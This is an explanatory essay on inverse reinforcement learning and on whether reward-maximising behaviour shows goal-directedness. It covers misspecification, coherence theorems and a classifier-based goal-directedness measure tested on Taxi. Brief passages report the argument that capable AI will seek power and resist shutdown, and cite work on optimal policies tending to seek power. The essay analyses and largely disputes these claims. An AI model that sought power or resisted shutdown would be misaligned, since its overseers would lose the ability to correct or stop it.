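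Equivalence doesn't distinguish a tiny error from a disastrous one, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions. Their measure first replaces each reward function with the smallest version that shaping and S'-redistribution can produce, where size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It then scales both versions to size 1 and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Subtracting the original functions entry by entry would make R and 100R look far apart even though they rank policies identically, and would make 0.001R and −0.001R look close even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

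Skalse and Abate conclude from this analysis that very mild errors in the model, such as a wrong value for the discount factor or another parameter, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. For example, suppose the agent in the corridor has reward function (a) and γ = 0.9, but the observer assumes γ = 0.8. Reward function (a) still fits the agent's behaviour, and so do all its shaped versions for γ = 0.8. One of these uses a potential of −20 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, which adds −16 for entering state 1 from state 2, 4 for each step the agent stays there, and 20 for leaving.

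With γ = 0.8, these additions cancel out. With γ = 0.9, staying in state 1 forever is worth 40. A robot that used this reward function with the agent's true discount factor would go to state 1 from anywhere and stay there, at the opposite end of the corridor from where the agent wants to be. If the observer had assumed γ = 0.89, a potential of −200 would have had the same effect. A method that selects for small or sparse rewards wouldn't return either function, but that helps the observer only if the agent's own rewards are small or sparse.

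Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem through S'-redistribution. If the observer believes that "right" succeeds half the time in some state, a method can add 100 to the reward for success and subtract 100 for failure without fitting the behaviour any worse. If "right" actually succeeds 60 per cent of the time, these changes raise its expected reward by 20.

These examples depend on the method choosing an unlucky member of the feasible set, and an observer with good reasons to restrict the candidates can avoid such choices. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness allows for this because it applies to any restricted set of reward functions, such as those that depend only on the state or on a few features. Their results still undermine the general hope that a nearly correct model of the agent must lead to a nearly correct reward function.

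### False beliefs that look like odd preferences

An agent plans with its own beliefs about the environment, which may differ from the observer's. In their review, Rawat and Rust treat the reward function, the beliefs and the discount factor as unknowns and show that a policy can't determine all of them. In the corridor, even a soft-optimal policy supplies only 8 numbers, while the unknowns are 13 rewards, one discount factor and, if the agent could believe that any action leads to any state, 52 probabilities.

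Suppose Alice takes the side passage to state 5, which is worth 8.1, although going straight through state 4 is worth 9. She may dislike state 4 by at least 0.9, as suggested earlier, or she may believe that the floor there could give way and trap her permanently. If she gives this a probability of q, going straight is worth 9(1 − q) to her, so she will prefer the side passage whenever q is above 10 per cent. If her choice comes from this belief, an observer who knows that the floor is sound, and assumes that she knows it too, will wrongly infer that she dislikes state 4.

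Convincing Alice that the floor was safe would distinguish the two explanations. She would go straight if the false belief was the reason for her detour, but would still go round if the reason was the dislike.

Economists usually deal with the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and warn that some methods rely on it implicitly. Model-free methods learn a reward function directly from recorded transitions without estimating the transition probabilities, but they still assume that the agent's expectations matched the recorded transitions.

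One can also assume the reward function and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025) assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They concluded that the servers' choices were suboptimal because their beliefs were distorted. This reward assumption is unusually safe because professionals want to win. But if servers also cared about saving energy for later games, the researchers would mistake some of that preference for a false belief.

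Limited attention can have a similar effect. Rawat and Rust mention work by Hoiles and colleagues (2020), who model an agent that must spend effort to find out which state it is in. Such an agent may choose badly because the information wasn't worth the effort, and an observer who doesn't account for that effort could mistake the bad choice for indifference to the outcome.

### Learning the biases from known rewards

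Researchers have built some biases into IRL. Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with their tendency to overvalue immediate rewards or to plan only a few steps ahead. Each such model covers only the biases its designers thought of. The alternative is to learn the biases from people whose reward functions are already known.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. Schwarzer and colleagues describe two algorithms from that paper, both based on a neural network whose structure imitates the repeated updates of the Bellman equation. The first starts with a set of policies and the reward function behind each. It trains the network to predict the policy from the reward function, so the network becomes a learned planner. Given a new agent's policy, it then adjusts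 a candidate reward function until the network predicts that policy. This requires the agent's complete policy, and nobody had extended the algorithm to continuous positions and movements. The second algorithm doesn't need known reward functions, but it relies on the agent being nearly optimal.

Supervised Reward Inference, the method of Schwarzer and colleagues, leaves out the planner. It trains on many tasks, each with recorded behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. One network summarises the behaviour as a list of numbers, and another uses this summary to predict the reward of a given state. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error of the predictions. For a new task, the program needs only recorded behaviour. In the corridor, if agents known to want state 1 always walked to state 5 in the training data, the program would learn that walking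 right is a sign of wanting state 1.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the training data grow, the predicted reward function approaches the average of the possible ones, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. As with Ramachandran and Amir's posterior mean, no policy has a higher expected value than one that is optimal for this average. If the behaviour contains no information about the goal, the method can only return the average reward over all tasks. The proof assumes, among other things, that:

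- rewards vary continuously from state to state
- the networks can represent the best possible prediction
- the labelled states cover the whole environment
- the training tasks and behaviour come from the same distribution as the new ones.

The last assumption serves the same purpose as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, because it means that the new agent's behaviour is related to its goals in the same way as in the training data.

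Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or move an object to a point. A score of 1 means being at the goal throughout, and 0 means being no closer on average than at the start. The "misleading" demonstrations in the table circled a wrong position, which depended on the true goal in a fixed way. The gestures only reached towards the goal, without moving the object.

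| Task and demonstrations | Supervised Reward Inference | Best of three imitation methods | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point, misleading | 0.93 | −0.93 | 0.96 |
| Move an object, misleading | 0.78 | −0.001 | 0.90 |
| Move an object, gestures | 0.82 | −0.001 | 0.90 |

The method also stayed nearly optimal when the arm reached for the mirror image of its goal. This behaviour resembles that of the agent that does its worst, and the known rewards in the training data removed the ambiguity. The imitation methods had no such data and assumed that the demonstrations were good, so they could not have succeeded. The comparison shows the value of labelled rewards more than the merits of this way of using them.

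The results in the table came from training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, the score for misleading demonstrations fell to 0.50 for reaching a point and 0.02 for moving an object. When the labelled states missed regions that a policy might explore, the program could also infer a reward function with false peaks there, which the policy could exploit.

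All the demonstrations came from programs that each had one fixed kind of error, so the tests don't show that the method can cope with the mixture of biases in a real person. People's goals are also hardest to label when they are least obvious. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that in such cases human judges could label the goals, or a program could estimate rewards from speech or facial expressions. Any consistent mistake in those labels would carry over into the learned relationship between behaviour and goals, and more data labelled the same way wouldn't correct it.

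## Whether being optimal for some reward function shows that an agent has a goal

Every method so far assumes that the observed agent has a goal and tries to identify it. It would be useful to test that assumption first, perhaps by checking whether the agent's behaviour is optimal for some reward function. Reinforcement learning researchers often treat goals and rewards as almost the same thing. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, examines Richard Sutton's claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward, and sets out to specify what goals must be like for this to hold. But even if every goal can be written as a reward function, it doesn't follow that every agent that maximises a reward function has a goal.

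### The triviality argument

Reward function (f) gives the corridor agent 1 for doing what it would do anyway and 0 for anything else. We can write a reward function like this for any agent. If the agent's behaviour depends on the past, the reward can depend on the past too. If it chooses at random between several actions, each of those actions can earn 1.

Rewarding an agent for following its habit may not make that habit optimal if a run can end. Suppose a run ends at state 5, and an agent that always goes right is in state 4. Going right earns 1 and ends the run. Going left first earns 0, but the two moves right that follow earn 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so going left is better. The habit becomes optimal again if all rewards stop after the agent first departs from it.

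Every agent is optimal for some reward function, including a falling stone and a robot with a random number generator controlling its motors. We therefore learn nothing about an agent from the fact that it maximises some reward function.

### Shah and Grace on coherence

This argument became important in a debate about advanced AI. Coherence arguments are meant to show that a capable agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility (utility is the economist's term for the value of an outcome). AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a typical example. Someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Starting with an apple, they will pay a little to swap it for a quince, a little more to swap that for a pear, and a little more to swap that for an apple. They then have an apple again, but less money.

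*There are no coherence theorems* sets out how people build on such examples. Theorems supposedly show that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a strategy when a better one is available. Sufficiently advanced AI won't do that, so it will be representable as maximising expected utility. Many people then add that such a system will probably look goal-directed, seek power and resist being shut down. (As its title suggests, the post disputes that any theorem supports the first step.)

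Rohin Shah, the first author of the work on Alice and the vase, objected to the last step in 2018. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function doesn't imply being goal-directed. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function, and so does one that always picks the option labelled "A". Shah still thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, but that the reasons for expecting this had to come from facts about people and how they build things.

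Katja Grace (2021) replied that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, while the practical question is what is likely. Coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more common without ruling any out. She also argued that behaviour that looks coherent from outside may come from preferences that conflict. In one of her examples, an assistant program:

1. buys a gym membership for $5 a week
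2. upgrades to one with morning classes for $7
3. accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings.

The user now pays $6 for a membership no better than the original $5 one. This exact sequence is optimal for some utility function. But if the program really prefers more money and better memberships, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change. Its makers have the same reason to change it, and a competitor without the problem would have an advantage. Grace guesses that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed, because an agent that stops working against itself wastes less effort.

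She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. AI Impacts adds that the pressure has an effect only if someone can detect the inconsistency, cares enough about the loss, and can change the preferences.

Grace's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks Shah showed that coherence is irrelevant to AI, but it is less useful to an observer who knows only an agent's policy. She compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy just to sit there together, while the couple in the other can't agree where to go. Neither car moves, so an observer has to look inside to tell them apart. Her point about probability also requires some idea of which utility functions are likely, which behaviour doesn't supply.

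### Reward only at the end

Another answer to the triviality argument is to restrict the reward function. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, John Wentworth (2024) argued that coherence is about whether an agent maximises utility over something specific, such as the state of the world at a much later time. If only the final state is rewarded, the agent earns nothing before then, which rules out reward function (f).

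This simplifies the Bellman equation, in which a state's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, for the best action. The immediate reward is zero before the end, so it drops out. Wentworth assumes that moves never fail, so the average reduces to the value of a single next state. The task ends at a fixed time T, so we can set γ = 1, but the value of a state now depends on how much time is left. The result is

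V(s, t) = max of V(s', t + 1), over all states s' within one move of s,

with V(s, T) = u(s), the reward for ending in s. A state is worth as much as the best state the agent can move to from it. The agent's goal appears only in u, and the equations for all earlier times are the same whatever the goal is.

Wentworth illustrates this with a game in which a player has a number from 0 to 99 and can change it over ten turns. Only the final number counts. A player with 23 can move to 22, 23, 25 or 70, so the value of 23 on one turn must equal the highest value of those four on the next, however the final numbers are scored. He concludes that a program whose stored values break this rule isn't maximising any utility over final numbers. This conclusion is too strong, because doubling every stored value for one turn breaks the rule without changing the choices of a program that always moves to the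 number with the highest stored value. It is therefore safer to test the program's choices than its stored values.

### Cookie, carrot, pizza

Suppose an agent holds one item of food and can keep it or make one swap. With a cookie it swaps for a carrot, with a carrot it swaps for a pizza, and with a pizza it swaps for a cookie. If these are its last choices before time T, they are optimal only if

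- u(carrot) ≥ u(cookie)
- u(pizza) ≥ u(carrot)
- u(cookie) ≥ u(pizza).

Together, these inequalities require all three foods to have the same value. Wentworth considers two rules for ties. Under the strict rule, an indifferent agent must choose at random. This agent never does, so each ≥ becomes > and no utility function fits. Under the lenient rule, an indifferent agent may do anything. A constant utility function then fits, but it fits every policy, so the test is informative only if we exclude constant functions.

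Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) uses the lenient rule. It proves that some policies are optimal only for constant final-state rewards, and that these are the policies whose choices force all final states to have equal value. Wentworth describes such choices as inconsistent preferences, meaning that the agent chooses A over B from one state and B over A from another. This definition is too narrow because it omits cycles, which a later step of his proof includes. The food agent never faces the same pair of foods twice, yet its choices force all three values to be equal.

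To prove the theorem for three foods, let the agent choose at times 1 and 2, with the same swaps available each time, and let only the food it holds at time 3 matter. Consider an agent with this policy:

| Choice | Food at the end | Food at the end after the alternative | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 2: swaps cookie for carrot | carrot | cookie | carrot ≥ cookie |
| Time 2: keeps carrot | carrot | pizza | carrot ≥ pizza |
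| Time 2: keeps pizza | pizza | cookie | pizza ≥ cookie |
| Time 1: keeps cookie | carrot | carrot | nothing |
| Time 1: swaps carrot for pizza | pizza | carrot | pizza ≥ carrot |
| Time 1: keeps pizza | pizza | carrot | pizza ≥ carrot |

The proof has four steps:

1. For each choice, follow the policy to the end, then do the same after the alternative. An agent that keeps its cookie at time 1 swaps it at time 2, so it ends with a carrot.
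2. The policy is optimal exactly when the agent's choice never leads to a worse final food than the alternative. If an inequality failed, the agent would gain by switching. If they all hold, the choices at time 2 are the best available. The values at time 2 are then as high as they can be, so the choices at time 1 are the best available too.
3. Suppose that, for every food, the inequalities require all the others to be worth at least as much. Then all the values are equal, and only a constant reward function fits.
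4. Otherwise, there is a food X that some other food doesn't have to match. Give 1 to X and to every food that must be worth at least as much as X, and 0 to the rest. This breaks no inequality, because anything that must match a food with value 1 also has value 1.

In the table, the carrot and the pizza must have equal value, but the cookie can be worth less. Taking the carrot as X gives 1 for a carrot, 1 for a pizza and 0 for a cookie, so the policy is optimal for an agent that wants anything other than a cookie. The agent that swaps every time can't be explained this way, because its last three choices already require all the values to be equal. The same steps work for any finite number of states and times.

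### How much the theorem rules out

An agent passes the lenient test if there is some state it never ends in, whatever it does earlier, because we can give that state a reward of 0 and every other state a reward of 1. Suppose the agent makes a single choice and can swap any food for any other. With three foods, 21 of the 27 fixed policies pass. With ten foods, 99.96 per cent pass, because the only policies that fail are those that end with a different food from each starting food.

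The strict rule is far more demanding in this case. Only policies that choose the same food from every start pass, which is 3 out of 27 policies with three foods and one in a billion with ten. But the rule is too strict for longer tasks. An agent that starts with a cookie and wants a carrot at time 3 can swap at time 1 or time 2, and the strict rule requires it to choose between these with equal probability because both lead to a carrot. An agent that always swaps at the same time would fail, even though it always gets what it wants.

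A list of the final states whose values the behaviour leaves unequal is more useful than a pass-or-fail result. Wentworth notes that each cycle makes the utility function a little more trivial, and that the theorem has an approximate version. If an agent's choices are all within a small error ε of the best, a contradiction between A and B means that their values differ by at most ε, instead of being equal.

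### Why the intermediate rewards must be zero

The earlier formula for a strictly optimal agent's feasible set shows where the theorem gets its force:

r(s, a) = ν(s) − γE[ν(s')] − g(s, a).

The function ν can be chosen freely because the rewards can be adjusted to fit it. If r must be zero and γ = 1, the formula becomes ν(s) = ν(s') + g(s, a), with a separate ν for each time. Since g is zero for the agent's own action, the value of ν stays constant along the agent's path to the end. The final rewards therefore fix ν at every earlier time.

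The problem returns if the agent can also earn rewards along the way. Suppose a pizza at the end is worth 5 and the other foods nothing, but the agent also earns 6 for every swap. It then does best to swap every time, even when that means giving up a pizza at the last moment. Wentworth similarly points out that any policy is optimal if each action it takes earns enough reward to outweigh everything that might come later.

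For this reason Wentworth thinks that most people who say "anything can be modelled as a utility maximiser" have misunderstood coherence. He makes an exception for Shah, who he says knew the argument was misleading by itself and used it to make another point. A system that fails the test can still be maximising something, but mostly something close in time to its own actions. Wentworth compares this to an electric field, which can take any form where there are charges but only certain forms in empty space. In reply to a comment on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, he adds that the theorem also extends to rewards that are sparse in time, provided there are long stretches in which the agent receives no reward.

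### A region without reward

Richard Ngo, who mentored Dylan Xu's work on a statistical measure of coherence in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024), suggested a version of the test for part of an environment. Draw a boundary around a region where the agent earns nothing, so that only leaving it brings a reward. Then check three things:

- whether the agent always takes the shortest path to the exit it uses
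- whether, for every pair of exits, there is a number k such that the agent always goes to one unless the other is at least k steps nearer
- whether these comparisons give a consistent ranking of all the exits.

The number k comes from discounting. An exit with reward u at a distance of d steps is worth an amount proportional to γ^d × u. The agent should therefore choose exit X over exit Y when

d_X − d_Y < log(u_X/u_Y) / log(1/γ).

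Suppose the corridor has exits at both ends, with a reward of 1 in state 1 and 1.2 in state 5, and γ = 0.9. The right-hand side is then 1.73, so the agent should go right unless the left exit is at least two steps nearer, which means going right from states 3 and 4 and left from state 2. Pausing in state 3 would be a sign of incoherence, because a delay reduces the value of either exit, but using different exits from different states would not. Discounting therefore removes the problem of agents with time to spare.

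A consistent ranking isn't enough, though, because the margins also have to add up. Suppose the agent chooses A over B unless B is at least three steps nearer, and B over C unless C is at least three steps nearer. It should then choose A over C even when C is three steps nearer. An agent that chose C in that case might still rank the exits in the order A, B, C, but no fixed rewards and discount factor would explain its choices. Ngo meant the three checks as the basis for a measure that would tolerate a few contradictions, not as proof that a reward function exists.

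### Environments in which every policy passes

Both versions of the test rely on different routes leading to the same state. Xu pointed out that every policy passes if an agent can never return to a state and at most one path connects any two states. One can show this by giving each final state a reward of −1 for every time the path to it departs from the agent's policy. This reward depends only on the final state, because only one path leads there. From any state, the agent does best by not departing again, which means following its policy.

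If a language model's state is the text so far and each action adds a word or part of a word, no two sequences of actions lead to the same text. Every language model is then coherent, however erratic its output. Xu found this result unsatisfying. One could describe the environment differently, for example by the facts that a text reports, but it isn't obvious how.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, raised the same problem in the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* and asked whether it affects the real world. As far as physicists know, the exact state of the world preserves a trace of everything that has happened. Someone's preference never to lie is therefore also, technically, an absurdly complicated preference about the positions of air molecules in 2050. Byrnes considers this irrelevant because, as far as anyone can measure, people can reach the same state by different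 routes. Wentworth agreed that the point was technically correct and added that the theorem assumes an agent that can see the whole state, which no real agent can do at the level of molecules.

### Who chooses the description of the outcome

Another comment on the theorem describes a building with two doors and two prize rooms. An agent goes to room A from the front door and to room B from the side door, although it could reach either room from either door. If the final states are just the rooms, these choices are both optimal only if the rooms have equal value. But if each final state also records which door the agent used, "room A from the front door" and "room A from the side door" are different outcomes, and a reward for walking straight ahead explains both choices. Wentworth confirmed this.

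So an observer who can choose the description after seeing the behaviour can make any policy pass, just as one who can choose the reward can make any policy optimal. A critic in the same discussion argued that one can define a system's target as whatever effects it has in the distant future. Wentworth replied that the theorem needs only a notion of what is far away in time and space, not a list of resources or other things an agent might care about. This reply addresses where the outcome is but not which differences between outcomes count, and the prize rooms show that the result can depend on those differences.

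The observer therefore has to choose the description before seeing the behaviour and for reasons independent of it, as with the choice of states when looking for sparse rewards. Experiments on choices can do this because the researchers decide which options a model chooses between. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) evaluates AI models using a branch of economics that works out what rationality implies for a finite set of choices, without specifying the models' beliefs or utility functions. If a model's choices contradict each other, that is evidence against its rationality, unless its preferences depend on some feature of the situation that the researchers left out.

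### Agents that care about how they act

Byrnes also objected that *Coherence of Caches and Agents* seems to recognise only two kinds of system, those that coherently pursue a long-term goal and uninteresting ones such as rocks. His example is Bob, who wants to get out of debt but also to act honourably.

Suppose Bob can clear his debt by lying to a customer, but he refuses and stays in debt. On another occasion he can clear it by working an extra month, and he does. If the only outcomes are "in debt" and "out of debt", Bob has chosen each over the other, so the two must have equal value. The test would classify him as indifferent to his debt, although he worked an extra month to pay it off.

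The extension to sparse rewards partly answers this objection. If Bob rarely has a chance to lie, his conduct brings him no reward or penalty most of the time, and his choices during those periods should be consistent. But to apply the test there, the observer has to know when Bob's conduct matters to him, which is part of what the observer was trying to find out. The test also can't be applied this way to an agent whose every action raises some question of conduct, because there are no such periods.

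### Uncertainty

In the theorem, the agent knows which state it is in and what each action will do. Allowing random outcomes is fairly easy, because the value of an action becomes an average over the states it may lead to. But Wentworth acknowledges that the proof fails if the agent isn't sure which state it is in. Its choices then depend on what it believes and remembers, so a function that assigns values only to states can't describe them.

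An agent may look inconsistent only because it learned something. If Alice takes the direct route one day and the side passage the next, she may have heard in between that the floor was unsafe. An observer who leaves her beliefs out of the state would find a contradiction in her preferences. Adding her beliefs to the state removes the contradiction, but it also gives the observer another way to explain away any inconsistency. Wentworth would like a theorem that derives an agent's beliefs and values together from its behaviour, but his own theorem doesn't attempt this.

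### What the restriction assumes

Wentworth's restriction assumes that the agent cares only about the final state. If a policy fails under this restriction, no final-state reward explains it except complete indifference, given the chosen description of states and the chosen final time. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that an agent will care only about outcomes, so it doesn't support the argument that Shah criticised. Someone who believes that advanced AI will care mainly about outcomes needs separate evidence, for example that its developers trained it by grading only the results of long tasks.

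A pass is harder to interpret. The clockwork toy that rolls right until it meets a wall passes, because a reward for ending as far right as possible fits everything it does. Yet nothing in the toy represents the end of the corridor, and it would roll into a hole just as readily. A pass is more informative when the agent could have failed in more ways. A policy that reaches the same place from many starting points, by routes that cross and offer frequent chances to go elsewhere, is much less likely to have passed by accident than one that had no alternative. The theorem does not distinguish between these cases, so an observer also needs to know how often a policy with no goal would have passed the same test.

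## Measuring goal-directedness with randomly drawn sparse rewards

One can estimate how often a policy with no goal would pass a test of coherence by drawing policies at random and counting how many pass. Dylan Xu, Richard Ngo and Martín Soto built a measure on this idea. It compares two ways of producing a policy. The first picks a random action in every state. The second draws a random reward function and then picks one of its optimal policies. A policy scores highly if the second procedure is much more likely to produce it than the first is. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, developed the measure further and tried a version of it on a language model.

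### The score and the three draws

The score of a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | reward function drawn first) / P(π | actions drawn directly).

The denominator is 1 divided by the number of deterministic policies. A score of 1 means the policy is not evidence for or against goal-directedness. Drawing the reward function at random avoids the triviality argument, because a random draw seldom produces a function that rewards an agent for whatever it already does.

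The numerator depends on how one draws the reward function. Xu and his colleagues use three draws:

- The **uniform draw** gives every transition, or every state, an independent random reward between −1 and 1.
- The **sparse draw** picks a number k, gives random rewards to k transitions chosen at random, and leaves the rest at zero.
- The **final-state draw** gives random rewards only to states in which a run can end.

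The five-state corridor has 108 fixed policies. If we draw state rewards uniformly and γ is close to 1, the agent does best by walking to the state with the highest reward and staying there. Each state has a 1/5 chance of being that state, so the policy of going right and staying in state 5 scores (1/5) ÷ (1/108) = 21.6. Most of the other policies score zero. The clockwork toy also scores 21.6, because it has the same policy.

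### A world with two states

An even smaller world shows how much the draw matters. It has two states, A and B, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other, so there are four fixed policies. If several are optimal for the same reward function, assume each is equally likely to be drawn.

| Policy | Random actions | Random state rewards | Random transition rewards, γ near 1 | One random rewarded transition |
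|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Always swap | 1/4 | 0 | 7/24 | 3/8 |
| Settle in A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 17/48 | 1/4 |
| Settle in B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 17/48 | 1/4 |

With state rewards, one state is better than the other, and the agent does best by going there and staying.

With transition rewards and γ near 1, what counts is the average reward per step. The agent can earn a by staying in A, b by staying in B, or (c + d)/2 by going back and forth, where c and d are the rewards for the two moves. Rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which changes no decision. The probability that a and b both fall below a number m is m², so the probability that swapping is best is the average of m² for m = (c + d)/2. This m has mean 1/2 and variance 1/24, and the average of its square is 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24. The two settling policies share the remaining 17/24. Always staying has no chance,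 because an agent in the worse state would do better to move. (With γ = 0.9 the move isn't always worth it, and always staying has a chance of about 3 per cent.)

With a single rewarded transition there are eight equally likely cases, because the reward can be on any of four transitions and can be positive or negative. A positive reward for staying in A makes settling in A optimal, and a positive reward for either move makes swapping optimal. A penalty for staying in A only rules out policies that stay there, so swapping and settling in B are both optimal and each gets half of that case. A penalty for moving from A to B leaves two optimal policies, always staying and settling in A. Adding up each policy's shares gives the last column.

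So always swapping scores 0, 7/6 or 3/2, depending on how the rewards are drawn. With a single rewarded transition it is the most goal-directed of the four policies, but with state rewards it ties for last. Sparsity alone doesn't explain the difference, because if we give a random reward to just one of the two *states*, the probabilities are the same as when both have rewards, and swapping still scores 0. Anyone using the measure has to decide before calculating whether "keep moving" can be a goal.

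Always staying gets its 1/8 entirely from penalties for moves that it never makes. Penalties have a similar effect in larger environments. Suppose every state has the same number of actions, at least two, and we put one penalty on a random action in a random state. Every policy that avoids that action is optimal. Each fixed policy avoids the same share of the possible penalties, and each time it is tied as optimal with the same number of other fixed policies, so single penalties produce all of them equally often. Since half of the single rewards are penalties, no policy can score below 1/2. Xu, Ngo and Soto instead expected many policies to score zero with only one rewarded transition, which would be right if the draw allowed only positive rewards.

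### Estimating the score with a classifier

An environment with ten states and four actions has about a million fixed policies, so one can't estimate a policy's probability by drawing reward functions and waiting for the policy to turn up. Xu and Rivera train a classifier instead. They draw half of the policies through reward functions and half directly, and a program learns to estimate the probability p that a given policy came from a reward function. Because both sources are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

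p = P(π | reward function) / [P(π | reward function) + P(π | actions)].

Dividing p by 1 − p cancels the denominator, which leaves

p/(1 − p) = P(π | reward function) / P(π | actions) = G(π).

For example, always swapping has probability 3/8 when one transition is rewarded and 1/4 when actions are random. An ideal classifier would return p = 0.6, and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which matches the score in the table. The same formula can compare two kinds of reward function, such as sparse and uniform.

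The formula is exact only if the classifier receives the whole policy and its environment. If it receives only a few features of the policy, p/(1 − p) is the ratio for all policies that share those features.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 environments with ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9. Moves never failed, and the agent could stay put in any state. They computed optimal policies for sparsely drawn rewards in half of the environments and chose random actions in the other half. They then gave two simple classifiers different kinds of information:

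- the policy itself, along with the transitions and the discount factor
- how many steps the policy takes to enter a loop from each state, and how long the loop is
- how many states lie within one move of the states that the policy visits, and in which states it stays put.

The number of actions that stay put was the most predictive feature, followed by the number of reachable states and then the distance to a loop. Policies with fewer staying actions and more reachable states scored higher. Combining the features raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted features.

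The classifiers failed to separate sparse from uniform draws, the comparison that isolates sparsity. One reason is that the sparse draws weren't very sparse. The number of rewarded transitions was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 40, so only a tenth of the draws had four or fewer. The experiment therefore shows that policies optimal for some reward function differ from random ones in these environments, but it provides almost no evidence about whether sparse goals produce distinctive behaviour.

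Even the difference from random policies depended on the environment. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions for environments with random transition probabilities and solved for the optimal policy under each. The most common policy came up between one and three times, and more sparsity didn't change this. They describe the distribution as roughly uniform. But if these environments were the same size as the others, a policy ten times as likely as the average would appear only about 0.1 times in 10,000 draws, so this count could easily have missed moderate differences in likelihood.

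### Keeping options open

Xu and Rivera chose their features with a theory of power-seeking in mind. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, studied which actions are optimal for randomly drawn reward functions. As Xu and Rivera restate it, the power of a state is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E averages over reward functions. The formula leaves out the reward for being in s, which the agent receives whatever it does next, and rescales the rest to an average per step. A state has high power if an agent there could do well whatever its goal turned out to be.

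In the two-state world with uniform state rewards, both states have a power of 1/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers between −1 and 1. If the agent could never leave A, A's power would be 0, the average of a single random number. If it could choose between three states from A, A's power would be 1/2. An optimal agent therefore tends to avoid getting stuck early, which fits the finding that policies with fewer staying actions scored higher.

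Xu and Rivera take this as evidence that their measure is related to power-seeking and to what people expect of goal-directed agents. The evidence is partly circular, since they trained the classifier to recognise optimal policies and gave it features that theory already linked to optimal policies. The features can also mislead in individual cases. For example, an agent that walks to a dead end and stays there because that is its goal has few states within reach and at least one staying action.

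Both the score and POWER also depend on the distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues remark that what optimal policies "tend" to look like seems to depend on one's prior beliefs. For example, one distribution in their work always assigns a reward of 1 to a particular state and 0 to all others. If we used it to calculate G in the corridor, with the reward in state 5, the corridor agent would get the highest possible score and an agent that settles in state 4 would get zero.

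### The taxi

Xu's next environment was Taxi, a standard test for reinforcement learning in which a program drives a taxi around a small grid to pick up a passenger and drop them off. It has 500 states and six actions. The reward is 20 for delivering the passenger, −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off, and −1 for every other step.

Exact calculation was impractical, so Xu and Rivera used trained policies in place of optimal ones. In the published version, they trained 50 policies on sparse rewards, where about 1 per cent of states had a real reward, and 50 on uniform rewards, for 10,000 episodes each. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of policy. This was a more serious test of sparsity than the ten-state environments, but a classifier can succeed by detecting any side effect of the training. They therefore applied the classifiers to other policies whose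 goal-directedness they thought they could guess.

| Policies | What they expected | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Taxi's own rewards | fairly sparse | like policies from uniform rewards |
| The same, with a search through simulated futures added | more goal-directed | about the same, with less confidence |
| The same, with half of the staying actions replaced | — | even more like policies from uniform rewards |
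| The same, with 70 to 80 actions changed so that the taxi gets stuck in loops | less goal-directed | about the same |

The last row is the most damaging. In a further check, Xu and Rivera swapped the taxi's actions in pairs: north with south, east with west, and pick up with drop off. The ratings still didn't change. A taxi that drove away from its passenger got the same rating as one that drove towards the passenger, as long as both stayed put in the same states. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays put.

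In an earlier run that looked more encouraging, Xu trained the example policies for 1,000 episodes and compared final-state rewards with uniform ones. The damaged policies got lower ratings, as he had hoped, and policies trained on Taxi's own rewards looked like those trained on final-state rewards. But the ratings began to fall once the Taxi policies had trained for more than about 10,000 episodes, even though more training should make a policy pursue its reward better. In the published version, the ratings stayed near zero however long the policies trained.

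Xu and Rivera suggest that this is because the taxi can deliver its passenger only once, while a policy trained on randomly placed rewards can circle around and collect the same reward repeatedly. If that is right, the classifier had learned to detect repeatable rewards and missed a goal that can be achieved only once. When Xu and Rivera raised the share of rewarded states from 1 to 10 per cent, the same policies moved much closer to the sparse end. They call the Taxi tests inconclusive, which seems fair for the measure itself, but the results for these particular classifiers are mostly negative.

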